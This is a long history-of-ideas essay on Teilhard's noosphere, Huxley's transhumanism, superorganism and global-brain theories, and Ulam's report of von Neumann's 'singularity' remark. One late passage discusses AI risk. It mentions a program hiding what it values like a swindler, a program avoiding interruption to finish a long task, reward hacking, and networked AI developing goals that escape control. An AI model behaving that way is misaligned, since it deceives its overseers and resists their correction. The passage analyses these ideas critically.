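Huxley met Teilhard in Paris in 1946, and they wrote to each other until Teilhard's death. By Huxley's account, they had been thinking along similar lines for decades. Since 1913 he had thought of human history and biological evolution as two phases of one process with a "critical point" between them. He later wrote that in modern scientific man evolution was at last becoming conscious of itself, a phrase that delighted Teilhard. After that, they influenced each other. Teilhard's 1947 essay cites a lecture by Huxley on the similarity between brains and societies, and Huxley acknowledged that Teilhard's writings and conversation had helped him define the individual's place in evolution.

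In Huxley's version, people are the part of nature that has learned how evolution works, so they must take responsibility for directing it. In his introduction to *The Phenomenon of Man*, dated December 1958, he praised the book warmly but rejected its supernatural conclusion. He would have preferred to call complexity a condition for mind rather than its cause. He admitted he did not fully understand the Omega Point, and he suggested in a footnote that Teilhard should have treated it as a new state "beyond which the human imagination cannot at present pierce". This suggestion comes closer to Vinge's prediction horizon than anything in Teilhard's own argument, although Huxley thought research on extra-sensory perception might offer a clue to what lay beyond.

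Campa shows from Huxley's early essays that he had wanted a religion compatible with science since at least 1923. Huxley named this belief in his short 1957 essay "Transhumanism", which defines the term as "man remaining man, but transcending himself" by realizing new possibilities of human nature. The Canadian lawyer and philosopher W. D. Lighthall had already used the word in a religious sense in 1940, and Huxley himself had used it in a 1951 lecture.

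The essay proposes a scientific study of what people could become, along with social conditions that would let more of them become it. Huxley believed that once enough people held this creed, humanity would be on the threshold of an existence as different from ours as ours is from that of Peking man, the fossil human that Teilhard had helped to study in China. Huxley set no date for this change and gave machines no special role in it. He did not describe people copying their minds into computers or building something more intelligent than themselves.

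Teilhard and Huxley both had biological technology in mind. Campa describes their outlook as eugenic, in that they hoped to improve humanity by controlling heredity. Teilhard de Chardin (1949), in *The Sense of the Species in Man*, called for "an ever more advanced eugenics", and Huxley was a prominent member of Britain's Eugenics Society. Later transhumanists who adopted Huxley's word "transhumanism" inherited its association with eugenics, but their interest in computers came from other sources.

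### Medawar's attack and the replies

The English translation of *The Phenomenon of Man* appeared in 1959 and quickly found admirers. Two years later the zoologist Peter Medawar, who had just won a Nobel Prize, reviewed it in the philosophy journal *Mind*. Medawar (1961) called most of the book "nonsense, tricked out with a variety of metaphysical conceits". He excused Teilhard of dishonesty only because Teilhard had taken such pains to deceive himself first.

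Medawar opened with a selection of Teilhard's aphorisms, including the claim that the best guarantee that a thing will happen is that it appears to us as vitally necessary. The end of Teilhard's 1947 essay depends on this principle. He reasons there that people could not bear to work for a humanity doomed to extinction, and concludes that something must survive. The premise may be true, but people's need to believe something is not evidence that it will happen.

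Medawar also objected to the science. Teilhard used words such as "energy" and "tension", which have exact meanings in physics, for things that nobody could measure. Medawar allowed that Teilhard's "psychic energy" might stand for information in the engineers' sense, but denied that the quantity of information measures consciousness. A telephone directory, for example, contains millions of bits but is not conscious. He added that no evidence showed that evolution had a main line.

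Medawar's complaint about thermodynamics was less damaging. Huxley had described evolution as running counter to the second law, under which disorder increases in an isolated system, and Medawar called this a confusion. Huxley's wording was wrong, since the Earth is not an isolated system. But he had also written that evolution climbs with the aid of the sun's energy, which is the standard explanation of how living things can become more ordered without breaking the law.

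Some of Teilhard's defenders thought critics of this kind had too narrow an idea of knowledge. An article titled *Teilhard de Chardin* attacked "scientific, aseptic positivism", which excludes questions about truth and value because science cannot verify them. It counted two biologists who had recently given the BBC's Reith lectures among the ablest exponents of this outlook. Medawar had given them in 1959. The defence would be stronger if Teilhard had presented his book as philosophy or prayer, but he asked people to read it "purely and simply as a scientific treatise", as Medawar did.

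Some Catholics and opponents of positivism also had doubts about the book. *Science Survey*, a column in a Catholic periodical, recommended first finding out how much of the book's interest depended on the confusion about evolution that Medawar had pointed out, and only then looking for theological insight or heresy in it. It also reported the priest A. Kenny's argument that Teilhard had attacked Descartes's conclusions about the mind but kept Descartes's assumptions. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, sympathized with the movement against reducing human life to science. Yet in a 1960 review, quoted in Club Troppo's *Michael Polanyi in 1960 on Teilhard de Chardin on evolution* (2023), he found the text so ambiguous that people with opposed views could read it with equal enthusiasm, and he thought it made no progress on the problems it addressed.

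### Does past complexity predict convergence?

Teilhard's claim that evolution tends toward complexity can be considered apart from his theology and his idea of psychic energy. The most complex organisms alive today are far more complex than anything alive three billion years ago. But the maximum can rise even if nothing favours greater complexity. Suppose that every lineage starts at the lowest possible level of complexity and then moves one level up or down at random, without ever going below that level. After 100 moves the average lineage will be about 8 levels up, and after 10,000 moves about 80. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould made this argument in *Full House* (1996), pointing out that bacteria are still the most common form of life.

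In this model the average height grows only as the square root of time, so progress slows down. There may also be an upward tendency, since natural selection sometimes rewards complexity, but we can't tell whether there is one just from the fact that complex creatures appeared late. Teilhard's series of molecule, cell, animal and society doesn't help, because he picked the steps that led to human beings and left out the far more numerous lineages that never took them.

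Convergence has even less support. Teilhard himself described it as a new law of nature that came into force with humanity, so he had to infer it from a single, unfinished case. Huxley tried to strengthen the case for convergence by contrasting the one human species with some 8,500 species of birds and more than half a million of insects, but this compares a species with whole classes of animals. The human family had also branched, and Teilhard's own 1951 diagram includes Neanderthals and other extinct humans.

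The earlier unions in the series also differ from the one Teilhard predicted. When cells formed bodies, they gave up living independently, and most gave up reproducing beyond the body, whereas Teilhard expected persons to become freer as they united. His examples of lovers and good teams show that union can enrich people on a small scale, but not that eight billion people would form a further mind. He conceded that no centre of superhuman consciousness had yet appeared. In *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, a sympathetic history, Heylighen (2011) finds the same gap in later versions of the idea, which do not explain how or why a new level of organization would emerge.

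Crowding cannot fill the gap, because it can produce war as easily as cooperation. World population growth, the main cause of crowding, has also slowed since the 1960s. Communication has kept growing, and a worldwide network now connects people, machines and stored knowledge much as Teilhard described. But he also predicted growing unanimity, which does not follow from growing contact.

It is hard to say what evidence would have counted against Teilhard's view. He responded to the wars and dictatorships of his time by saying that planetary changes are slow and that humanity might be advancing almost imperceptibly "in spite of all evidence to the contrary". That could be true over millions of years, but on that scale a century of closer contact between people is no evidence for his view either.

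Even if people were converging, they might never fully converge. A quantity can approach a limit for ever without reaching it. If disagreement halved every century, for example, some would always remain. Teilhard, however, reasoned that a convergent process must reach its natural limit. He derived the Omega Point from the image of a cone, much as Adams derived his final phase from the ether.

Recent writers who still find the noosphere useful tend to leave out the culmination Teilhard predicted. Vidal (2021), in *Teilhard's Formation of the Noosphere*, goes through the 1947 essay passage by passage to update it with current science, and he questions the assumption that evolution has a culmination. Turner would keep the word for a planet on which an intelligent species has developed advanced technology and learned not to wreck the systems that keep it alive. On this view, people would have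 to achieve the noosphere by making and keeping agreements, and they could fail.

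## Society as one organism: from Spencer to the global brain

Teilhard de Chardin's search for the organs of the noosphere extended a comparison at least as old as Plato. In Plato's ideal republic, councillors, soldiers and common people correspond to reason, will and passion. In the seventeenth century, Thomas Hobbes described the state as an artificial man with magistrates for joints and rewards and punishments for nerves. In his 1860 essay *The Social Organism*, the English philosopher Herbert Spencer remarked that these two comparisons cancelled each other out, and he tried to make a better one from the biology of his day. Later writers went much further, claiming that people and their computers were turning into a brain for the planet.

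### Spencer's likenesses

Spencer listed four ways in which societies resemble living bodies and, he thought, nothing else:

- They start small and grow, some of them ten-thousandfold.
- Their structure becomes more complex as they grow.
- Their parts come to depend on one another so heavily that each can live only if the rest do.
- The whole outlives its parts, which are born, work and die while it carries on.

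In *Principles of Sociology*, Spencer later gave most weight to mutual dependence. If an animal's lungs stop, its heart soon stops too, and if miners stop work, so do ironworkers.

Spencer also listed four differences between a society and an organism: a society has no fixed outline, its members do not touch, they can move about, and all of them have feelings, whereas in an animal only special tissue feels. He thought he could explain most of these away. Many plants also lack a definite outline, and a farm stays in place when the farmer travels. The gaps between people seemed more serious, because the parts of a body coordinate by passing signals through living tissue. He answered that people have language, which serves the same function as nerves but works at a distance.

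In 1860, Spencer compared Parliament to a brain. He wrote that it averages the interests of the various classes as the brain averages the interests of the body, and that it works from representations of those interests rather than from direct contact with them. He also compared the telegraph wires beside railways to the nerves beside arteries, and the wire that controlled rail traffic to the branch of the sympathetic nerve that controls the flow of blood. The passage on Parliament suggests that Spencer did see a brain-like structure in society, although Francis Heylighen, the Belgian cyberneticist whose history of the global brain goes back to Spencer, writes that he missed any such structure because he had no concept of a global information network.

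Spencer denied that society has a mind that can feel. In the higher animals, he argued, the nervous system does all the feeling and the other organs serve it. In a society, no one class can become the only one that feels, because people are too mobile and manual workers need their feelings to do their jobs. Since a society has no "social sensorium", or common organ of feeling, it cannot be happy or miserable. He concluded that society "exists for the benefit of its members", and that its claims count only so far as they express theirs.

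Spencer's four likenesses between societies and organisms are weaker evidence than he believed, because other things share them. A forest also grows, becomes more complex, contains species that depend on one another, and outlives its trees. Spencer expected a fully developed telegraph system to reveal further parallels, but this was a safe prediction because someone looking for parallels can usually find another.

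### Wheeler's ant colony

In August 1910, William Morton Wheeler, an American expert on ants, told an audience of biologists at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, that an ant colony is actually an organism, not just similar to one. In *The Ant-Colony as an Organism*, he defined an organism as a coordinated system of activities for feeding, reproducing, and protecting itself and its offspring, then presented evidence that a colony fits this definition.

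His best evidence was the division of labour in reproduction. In an animal's body, only the germ cells, which give rise to eggs and sperm, leave descendants, while the other cells work and die. In a colony, the queen and the young males and females correspond to the germ cells, and the normally sterile workers and soldiers correspond to the rest of the body. A newly mated queen is like a fertilized egg, except that she can fly and choose where to settle. She raises a few undersized workers from her body's reserves, and they feed her while she lays the next brood. A colony can last thirty or forty years, although its workers live for three or four at most.

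Colonies also repair themselves. If an experimenter removes all the workers from a young colony, a well-nourished queen will raise new ones. If the experimenter removes the queen instead, a worker often develops ovaries and starts to lay eggs, though she cannot mate and so cannot fully replace the queen. Wheeler called this leaderless arrangement "a kind of communistic anarchy" and dismissed writers who explained it by a "spirit of the hive" or some other invisible director.

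Wheeler also counted human society as a true organism, but he offered no comparable evidence for it. His case for ants is so strong because sterile workers serve a few breeders. Humans have no such caste, so a person can do well at the group's expense and still leave children.

### A memory for the world

Paul Otlet and H. G. Wells were more interested in society's memory than in its body. Otlet, a Belgian, founded the field of documentation, now called information science, and designed a system of linked documents. In 1935 he imagined machinery that would record everything in the universe, including everything about humanity, as it happened. Anyone could call up a passage on a personal screen from an armchair, enlarged and limited to the subject they wanted. In 1938 Wells, the novelist, published *World Brain*, which proposed a permanent world encyclopaedia that a large staff would keep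 up to date and everyone could consult.

Neither man had a clear idea of the technology this would take. They thought of filing systems, microfilm and the telephone. Tim Berners-Lee launched the World Wide Web in 1991, and Wikipedia followed ten years later. Together they gave readers much of what the two men had asked for, though volunteers rather than a permanent staff write Wikipedia.

Wells expected an encyclopaedia to give humanity a common understanding, then a common purpose, and finally peace. But a common understanding does not guarantee the other two, since two governments can agree on the facts about a province and still both want it. An encyclopaedia also only stores information until someone looks it up. Later writers who wanted to call a worldwide network a brain had to explain how it could learn or control anything, and they turned to cybernetics to do so.

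### Turchin's metasystem transition

Valentin Turchin, a Soviet physicist and computer scientist who emigrated to the United States, worked out a theory of levels of control in *The Phenomenon of Science* (1977). He chose the title as a tribute to Teilhard's *The Phenomenon of Man*.

A household thermostat shows what Turchin meant by a level. The thermostat controls the temperature of a room, and a person who turns its dial controls the thermostat. In a metasystem transition, similar systems come together under a new mechanism that controls how they behave and multiply. They form a single higher-level system, which can itself become part of another transition. Single cells became animals in this way. In *A Dialogue on Metasystem Transition*, Turchin (1999) treated these transitions as the quanta of evolution, the separate jumps by which it advances.

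In *The Phenomenon of Science* he set out a chain in which each stage controls the one before:

- Movement is control of position. An animal that can swim can change where it is.
- Irritability is control of movement. The animal swims away when something touches it.
- The complex reflex is control of irritability. Nerves combine signals from several senses, and the response depends on all of them.
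- Association is control of reflexes. A dog that has heard a bell before every meal begins to salivate at the bell.
- Human thinking is control of association. People can call up and combine ideas when nothing around them prompts it.
- Culture is control of thinking. Language, logic and science shape which thoughts people have and which they accept.

Turchin expected that in the next transition, humans would connect their nervous systems directly and become parts of a "super-being", as cells had become parts of animals.

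Turchin's chain improves on Spencer's list because a critic can check what controls what, and how. A physiologist can trace the nerves involved in a reflex. It is less clear what controls what in culture, because no single mechanism directs people's thoughts as a brain directs muscles, and people change their culture as well as being shaped by it. Turchin also chose his stages by looking back from human beings, as Teilhard had, so the chain does not show how likely another transition is or when it might come.

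Other systems theorists tried to make the comparison between societies and organisms more exact. The American James Grier Miller listed the functions that any living system must perform, such as taking in materials, converting them and distributing them. In a society, mines, refineries and transport networks do these jobs. *The Global Superorganism* (Heylighen, 2007) combined this list with a definition of life from the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. They defined a living system as a network of processes that keeps producing its own components, and they called this self-production autopoiesis. Society seems to fit the definition, since people produce people and tools, and the tools help to produce more of both.

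But Maturana and Varela also required a living system to organize itself without outside help and to make its own boundary. Every country imports some of its people, goods and knowledge, so Heylighen decided that only global society is truly self-producing. He compared it to a hermit crab, which lives in a shell it did not make, with the atmosphere and the Earth's crust as the shell. He was now loosening the definition to fit the case, and he admitted as much when he wrote that he cared less whether society is strictly a superorganism than whether it is useful to model it as one. That is reasonable, but it means the model has to produce something that a plainer description of society would not.

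### The cybiont, the global brain and Metaman

Joël de Rosnay, a French systems scientist, was one of three popular writers who developed the idea further. He independently reached a theory much like Turchin's and called the planetary organism the cybiont. He proposed studying it by following the flows of energy, materials and information through society, as a physiologist follows them through a body. He also hoped that humanity would stop behaving like a parasite on the Earth and become its partner.

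Peter Russell, a British physicist with an interest in Eastern religions, coined the phrase "global brain", the title of his 1982 book. He trusted meditation more than technology to bring people together. Gregory Stock, an American biologist, treated machines as full parts of the social organism in *Metaman* (1993). Principia Cybernetica Web's *References on the Global Brain / Superorganism* describes the book as an optimistic picture with many statistics on economic, social and technical progress.

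Russell also had a numerical argument, which the German complexity theorist Gottfried Mayer-Kress developed for the internet age. In this argument, complex systems tend to jump to a new level of organization once they have enough parts in close enough communication. Russell and Mayer-Kress believed that the brain had about ten billion neurons and that the world would soon have about as many people. Heylighen points out that the accepted figure for the brain is nearer 100 billion. Later counts put it at about 86 billion, and demographers expect world population to peak at little more than ten billion this century, so by Russell's own argument humanity will probably never reach the threshold.

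The argument would have been weak even with the right number. An African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person, and a brain has just as many under anaesthetic as it does awake. How the neurons connect and what they do is what matters, and counting people doesn't measure the equivalent of either in a society.

### A web that learns from its readers

Turchin and the systems scientist Cliff Joslyn began the Principia Cybernetica Project in 1989, and Heylighen joined them the next year. They used the internet to build a shared philosophy from cybernetics and evolutionary theory. Heylighen later founded the Global Brain Group with the American mathematician Ben Goertzel, whom he met in 1996. Turchin, de Rosnay, Stock, Russell and Mayer-Kress all joined, which put people who had written about the same idea separately in contact. The members did not agree on where a global brain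 would lead. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Social Superorganism and its Global Brain* leaves open whether humanity will merge into one "super-being" or whether the network will turn individuals into more capable "meta-beings".

In 1996 Heylighen and his doctoral student Johan Bollen proposed making web links work more like synapses, the junctions between neurons. Under a rule that the psychologist Donald Hebb put forward in 1949, a synapse tends to grow stronger when the neurons on both sides of it are active together. Web links, by contrast, stay as the page's author left them. Heylighen and Bollen wanted links to strengthen when readers used them, and a route that readers often followed to be shortened to a single link.

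Suppose a website has pages on bread, yeast and fermentation. The bread page links to yeast but not to fermentation, and the yeast page links to fermentation. All link weights start at zero, and each click adds 1 to the weight of the link clicked. A reader who goes from bread to yeast to fermentation also adds 0.5 to the weight of a hidden shortcut from bread to fermentation, which the site displays once its weight reaches 5.

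| Stage | Bread to yeast | Yeast to fermentation | Bread to fermentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten readers take the long route | 10 | 10 | 5 (now visible) |
| Twenty more take the shortcut | 10 | 10 | 25 |

If the bread page lists its links in order of weight, the shortcut now comes first, and later readers reach fermentation in one click rather than two. This change happened without anyone planning it or any reader doing extra work.

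Bollen and Heylighen tested rules like these on a network of 150 common English nouns, initially linked at random. Volunteers moved through the network by choosing the available word that seemed most closely related to the current one. Sensible links soon replaced the random ones. For example, the strongest links from "knowledge" came to include "education" and "experience". The two researchers later adapted the method to recommend material in a digital library.

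The experiment showed that simple rules can collect associations that people already share. The volunteers supplied all the judgment, though, and the network discovered nothing that they did not know. The bread example also shows how the method can go wrong. Once the shortcut is at the top of the list, some readers will click on it because of its position, and every click strengthens it. This feedback can turn an early accident into a lasting preference, and anyone willing to pay for clicks can produce the same effect on purpose.

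Heylighen came to see the learning web as one case of stigmergy, in which individuals coordinate through the traces they leave in a shared medium, as ants do with scent trails. On the web, these traces include clicks and half-finished Wikipedia articles that prompt the next reader to improve them.

Heylighen connects this process with the singularity in *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*. He writes that if technical progress is accelerating hyperbolically, extending the curve gives a singularity around 2040, and he takes this date to mark the transition to a global brain. As with von Foerster's doomsday, the date is only the point where the formula fails, and nothing in the curve implies that a global brain will follow.

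One of his own examples suggests that human reading speed might limit the acceleration. He estimates that information now travels about 100 billion times faster than it did two centuries ago, when couriers on horseback carried letters at an average of 0.03 bits per second. People's reading speed has not increased nearly as much. As long as human minds do the thinking in a global brain, faster cables will help only until information arrives as fast as people can absorb it.

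### The problem of free riders

Evolution has joined small organisms into larger ones several times, but biologists consider such mergers rare and difficult. The obstacle is free riders, group members that benefit from cooperation without contributing to it.

Suppose ten neighbours can each pay 10 coins into a fund that doubles the money and divides it equally among all ten. If everyone pays, each receives 20 coins and gains 10. If one neighbour doesn't pay, everyone receives 18, so he gains 18 and the others gain 8. Each neighbour does better by not paying, whatever the others do, and if they all reason this way, the fund stays empty.

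The cells of a body largely avoid this problem because they carry the same genes. A skin cell that works and dies helps copies of its own genes in the egg or sperm. When cells stop cooperating and multiply for themselves, the result is cancer. Ant colonies have free riders too. Wheeler described queens that enter another species' nest, behead its queen, and have her workers raise their young.

Heylighen and the American psychologist Donald Campbell took the objection seriously. In a 1995 paper they concluded that humanity is not yet a superorganism and faces serious obstacles to becoming one. Heylighen has since compared human society to sponges and slime moulds, whose cells can live alone or together. Spencer had used both as examples.

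The two men also proposed a way round the obstacles. Where people communicate closely and imitate one another, the majority presses the minority to conform, and a free rider usually acts alone. In the example of the fund, the neighbours could threaten to shun anyone who does not pay, and the threat would work on a man who valued their company at more than 8 coins. Groups whose rules encourage cooperation then do better than other groups, and their rules spread. Heylighen argues that cooperation will extend further across the world as communication does.

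This argument works better for tribes than for a planet. Conformity makes people follow the same rules whether or not the rules are good, so competition between groups is needed to eliminate bad ones, and a single world society would have no competitors. John Stewart, an Australian writer on evolution, proposed another mechanism with the same gap. As Heylighen explains it, a warlord who begins by exploiting a community may end up protecting it and suppressing cheats, because otherwise a rival warlord will push him aside. A ruler of the whole world would lack this incentive because he would have no rivals.

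Heylighen has a better reply for knowledge. Sharing an idea does not use it up, and people who write a blog post or upload a program may gain a reputation by doing so, so they have little reason to hold back. This helps explain why Wikipedia works, but it does not solve the problem for things that run out, such as fish stocks, where one country's gain is another's loss.

### Freedom and ownership

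The image of citizens as cells has often served people in power. When the common people of ancient Rome rebelled, the consul Menenius Agrippa told them that the hands should not turn against the other organs, because the whole body would die. Marxists later objected that this image protects the ruling class, and free-market economists objected that it subordinates individuals to a collective. Heylighen acknowledges that the idea now reminds people of Hitler's and Stalin's states.

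He replies that the critics have an outdated picture of organisms as hierarchies controlled from the top. Biologists now think most of a body's processes are decentralized, and that their order comes from the interactions of many parts that act on their own. On the Principia Cybernetica Web, he wrote that further integration would therefore increase individual freedom and diversity.

This is partly right, since a society with more division of labour offers more kinds of work. But his answer to the free-rider problem depends on majorities imposing their beliefs on minorities, and he also predicts a global consensus on values. The pressure to conform that restrains cheats would also restrain dissidents. Spencer's principle at least puts the interests of a society's members first. If the society as a whole feels no pleasure or pain, it has no claims of its own against them. A planetary mind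 that could feel might have such claims, which is a problem for anyone who hopes for one.

PESA Agora's *Wiring the global brain* (2019) raises the more practical question of who owns the network. Undersea cables carry about 99% of internet data. By 2019, Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Amazon used more than half of international bandwidth and partly owned eight times as many cables as they had five years earlier. In Heylighen's simulations, a link grows stronger when it benefits the people and devices that use it, but a company that controls the real network can instead strengthen the links that benefit itself.

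### People inside the system

Global-brain writers expect a higher intelligence to include people, whereas Good's intelligence explosion takes place among machines alone. Vinge falls somewhere between them, since he listed a network that wakes up as one of several routes to the singularity. In *Global Brain*, Last (2020) describes a "distributed singularity" that people and their communication networks would form together. *A World of Views* (2014) goes further and redefines the singularity as the growth of intelligence since the beginning of civilization. By that definition the singularity is certain, because it is already under way, but the term no longer implies anything definite about the future.

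In Harvard's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025), the economist Glen Weyl also says that superhuman intelligence already exists in corporations, democracies, religions and cultures, which have abilities beyond those of individuals. He thinks digital systems become dangerous when engineers separate them from people, because the systems then lack the feedback that would keep them stable.

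*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) uses the idea of autopoiesis, or self-production, to argue that today's AI will not turn against humanity. Living things must keep producing themselves or die, so natural selection has given them drives to survive and compete for resources. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, does not maintain itself in this way. It produces text for people and takes its goals from their requests, so Heylighen sees no reason why it would try to dominate anyone.

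Philosophers such as Nick Bostrom believe that a machine could be dangerous without any inherited drives. They hold that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, even one as silly as making as many paperclips as possible (the orthogonality thesis), and that almost any goal would give a machine reason to protect itself and gather resources (instrumental convergence). Heylighen answers that a machine with intelligence but no broader values could not tell which facts matter. It would have to work out the effects of each action on everything else, and the number of combinations would overwhelm any computer, a difficulty known as the frame problem. He thinks that language models avoid this problem because they learn what is relevant from human writing, and learn human values along with it.

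His answer shows at most that no machine can pursue a goal perfectly, but people do a great deal of damage with rough plans. A program might also learn what people value without acting on it, as a swindler does. Even without a drive to survive, a program that a user has given a long task has a reason to avoid interruption, since it could not otherwise finish. Heylighen himself discusses reward hacking, in which a program finds a way to score well in training without doing what its designers intended, and which requires no wish for power.

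Keeping people in the system may not make it safe. The philosopher Susan Schneider (2026), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, agrees that AI systems, their users and connected devices will form one or more global brains, and argues that many people are already becoming nodes in one. But she expects these networks to develop goals of their own, and she treats controlling them as a separate problem from controlling any one AI. Weyl relies on human feedback to keep digital systems stable. In a network like the one Schneider describes, the people giving that feedback would get much of their information from the system they were supposed to correct.

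## A reported conversation: Ulam and von Neumann

Most histories of the technological singularity start with John von Neumann, the Hungarian-born mathematician who helped develop the electronic computer. The usual evidence is a single sentence written by his friend Stanislaw Ulam, a Polish-born mathematician at the Los Alamos laboratory. It appeared in an obituary that the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society* published in May 1958, fifteen months after von Neumann's death.

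### What Ulam wrote

Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, drew on a friendship of 25 years. On the fifth page, he recalls von Neumann's fear that people might one day stop valuing abstract science, and quotes him directly: "The interests of humanity may change". In the next sentence, now famous, Ulam describes a conversation that centred on the ever faster progress of technology and changes in the way people live. This progress, he writes, gives the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs "as we know them, could not continue".

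Ulam put no part of this conversation in quotation marks. Elsewhere in the obituary he used them for remarks he remembered, such as von Neumann's joke at Los Alamos that modern mathematics can be applied after all, so he probably did not mean readers to take "essential singularity" as von Neumann's exact words.

Ulam also gave no date, so the conversation could have taken place at any time in those 25 years, and he did not name the people in it. In other anecdotes he wrote that von Neumann "mentioned to me" some belief, or that he remembered a discussion, but here he wrote only "one conversation". He was presumably present, since he could describe it, but he did not say who brought up the singularity.

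Ulam and von Neumann may not have discussed a singularity. Ulam wrote, in the present tense, that progress "gives" the appearance of approaching one, so he may have been reporting what the two men concluded or adding his own comment on the subject they had discussed.

### The draft sent to Oppenheimer

Letters between Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958), in the archives of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, show that Ulam had written the sentence by the end of 1957. On 30 December he sent the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, the institute's director, a "tentative and preliminary first draft". He had written it in haste to meet a deadline, and he asked what to leave out or add. The sentence is on the eighth page of the typescript, worded exactly as it later appeared in print. Oppenheimer answered on 9 January that he "would not change a word".

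Ulam revised the article anyway. Just before the singularity passage, for example, he had credited some mathematicians with "divination", which he changed to "intuition". He also added a story about driving past Civil War battlefields with von Neumann. He left the singularity sentence alone, so it was not an editor's addition or a slip that he had no chance to correct.

The draft does not make the sentence better evidence of what von Neumann said, because Ulam is still the only witness to the conversation. Oppenheimer knew von Neumann well, but he was approving the article as a whole and did not mention the conversation.

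### Poles and essential singularities

Ulam was writing for mathematicians, for whom "essential singularity" is a technical term. They classify singularities by how a function behaves near them, and *Essential singular point*, in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, gives the standard definitions. A function grows towards infinity near a pole, whatever the direction of approach, but has no limit, finite or infinite, at an essential singularity.

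The function 1/z has a pole at zero. Its size is 10 at a distance of 0.1 from zero and 100 at a distance of 0.01, whatever the direction. The function e^(1/z) has an essential singularity there. Here z is a complex number, a point on a plane with the ordinary numbers along the horizontal axis and multiples of i, the square root of −1, along the vertical one. The value of e^(1/z) depends on the direction of approach:

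| Direction | At distance 0.1 | At distance 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| From the right | 22,026 | 2.7 × 10^43 |
| From the left | 0.000045 | 3.7 × 10^−44 |
| From above | −0.84 + 0.54i | 0.86 + 0.51i |

As z approaches zero from the right, e^(1/z) grows without limit. From the left it shrinks toward zero, and from above it keeps circling at a size of 1 without settling. The French mathematician Émile Picard proved that in any region around an essential singularity, however small, a function takes every finite value infinitely often, with at most one exception. For example, e^(1/z) equals 5 at points about 0.15, 0.016 and 0.0016 from zero.

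A hyperbolic growth curve has a pole, and anyone who knows that the pole is close can expect growth without limit. But knowing that an essential singularity is close gives almost no information about the values ahead. If Ulam used the term "essential singularity" precisely, the metaphor concerns unpredictability more than speed.

The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder reads it this way in Backreaction's *What is a singularity?* (2014). Her example is the function e^(−1/x), which falls to zero, along with all its rates of change, as x falls to zero from the right. A quantity that stays at exactly zero until time 0 and then follows this function has a smooth join at time 0. An observer with a complete record up to that point would forecast zero for ever, yet by time 1 the quantity has reached 0.37. Hossenfelder does not think technology will behave like this. She sees no reason to expect predictability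 to break down in principle, and adds that nobody has managed to predict people of average intelligence either.

Ulam's next page gives this reading some support. He writes that von Neumann's vast knowledge of history shaped his view of the future through "a sort of analytic continuation". This term, from the same branch of mathematics, means extending a function beyond the region where it is known, which is possible because even a small known region determines the rest. For example, the sum 1 + z + z² + … has a finite value only when the absolute value of z is less than 1, and there it equals 1/(1 − z). The formula also gives values outside that region, such as −1 at z = 2.

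Multiplying the formula by (1 − z) removes its pole at z = 1, but no multiplication of this kind removes an essential singularity. On this interpretation, Ulam was describing a point past which even von Neumann could not extend history from what he knew. Ulam took some care over his mathematical language here, since he replaced "analytic prolongation" in the draft with the usual English term.

There are also reasons to doubt the interpretation. Ulam's sentence begins with accelerating progress, which fits a pole better than an essential singularity, and "essential" is an ordinary English word. Ulam liked to use technical terms for effect, as when he describes von Neumann walking in small steps with "considerable random acceleration". This habit makes it more likely that the phrase "essential singularity" was Ulam's own.

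One of von Neumann's earlier forecasts had been wrong. According to Ulam, most of his guesses about the approach and course of the Second World War were amazingly accurate, but after the war he thought another calamity was extremely likely almost at once. Ulam suspected that von Neumann overestimated how rationally events would unfold, perhaps because of his work on game theory, the mathematics of strategy.

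### Technology on a finite Earth

Von Neumann described a danger from accelerating technology in his own words in *Can we survive technology?* (1955), an essay he wrote for *Fortune* magazine while he was a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission. He argued that technology was heading for a crisis because the Earth was too small for it.

Since the eighteenth century, he wrote, industry had gained cheaper energy, easier control and faster communication. But greater speed had enlarged the area that tasks affected more than it had shortened the tasks. People's reaction times and habits fix how long most things take, so a faster technology lets an organization do something bigger in the same time. For nearly two centuries there had been room to expand, and expansion had absorbed the tensions that progress created, but operations were now approaching the size of the planet.

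Von Neumann saw the first signs of this in war. By 1940 even the larger countries of continental Western Europe were too small to survive a major defeat in the field, and only Russia was large enough. He expected nuclear weapons to soon make existing nations as unstable in war as a country the size of Manhattan would have been against the weapons of 1900.

Von Neumann's other main example was control of the climate. He noted that carbon dioxide from coal and oil might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit. Spreading a thin layer of coloured matter over an ice field could melt it, at a cost comparable to building a railway system. Measures in the Arctic might change the weather in temperate countries, which would tie nations together even more closely than the threat of nuclear war had. He thought banning such technologies would not work because the useful ones could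 not be separated from the harmful ones.

Parts of the essay resemble Ulam's sentence. Von Neumann expected the crisis to grow far beyond earlier patterns by 1980, and he wrote that "nobody can say" when or how it would end. He thought that people could not predict how technology would change politics and society, and that most first guesses were wrong. But he did not expect humanity to be displaced. He hoped that people would survive, as they had before, by making a long series of small, correct decisions.

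The essay discusses automation but not machines that improve themselves. Von Neumann described machines with 10,000 vacuum tubes that performed millions of operations a second, and he expected them to take over much industrial control and planning. *Defense in Atomic War*, a short piece from about the same time, estimates that the overall capacity of computers had nearly doubled every year since 1945, a thousandfold increase in ten years. Von Neumann was also working on a theory of machines that could build copies of themselves. He had most of the ideas needed for an argument like Good's, but in these two pieces he used computers to illustrate the growth of industrial efficiency and the increasing complexity of weapons.

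Von Neumann's reasoning assumes that human beings set the pace, so faster technology spreads over more space. That assumption would no longer hold in the intelligence explosion Good described, because machines would take over the work of designing machines, and human reaction times would no longer limit how fast the next one arrives.

### From paraphrase to quotation

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) printed Ulam's sentence in full and correctly introduced it as a paraphrase. Vinge commented that von Neumann seemed to be "still thinking of normal progress", not of the superhuman intellect that Vinge considered the essence of the singularity. Without such intellect, Vinge expected only a glut of technical riches that people would never properly absorb. The *Fortune* essay suggests that he was right about von Neumann. But he also wrote that von Neumann "even uses the term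 singularity", which is more than Ulam had reported.

Twelve years later, in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) said that a mathematical singularity is a place where some regularity is lost, and that nothing need become infinite there. That definition covers essential singularities as well as poles. He cited Ulam for the notion that progress might become incomprehensibly complex and rapid, and distinguished this from his own prediction of minds more creative and intelligent than ours.

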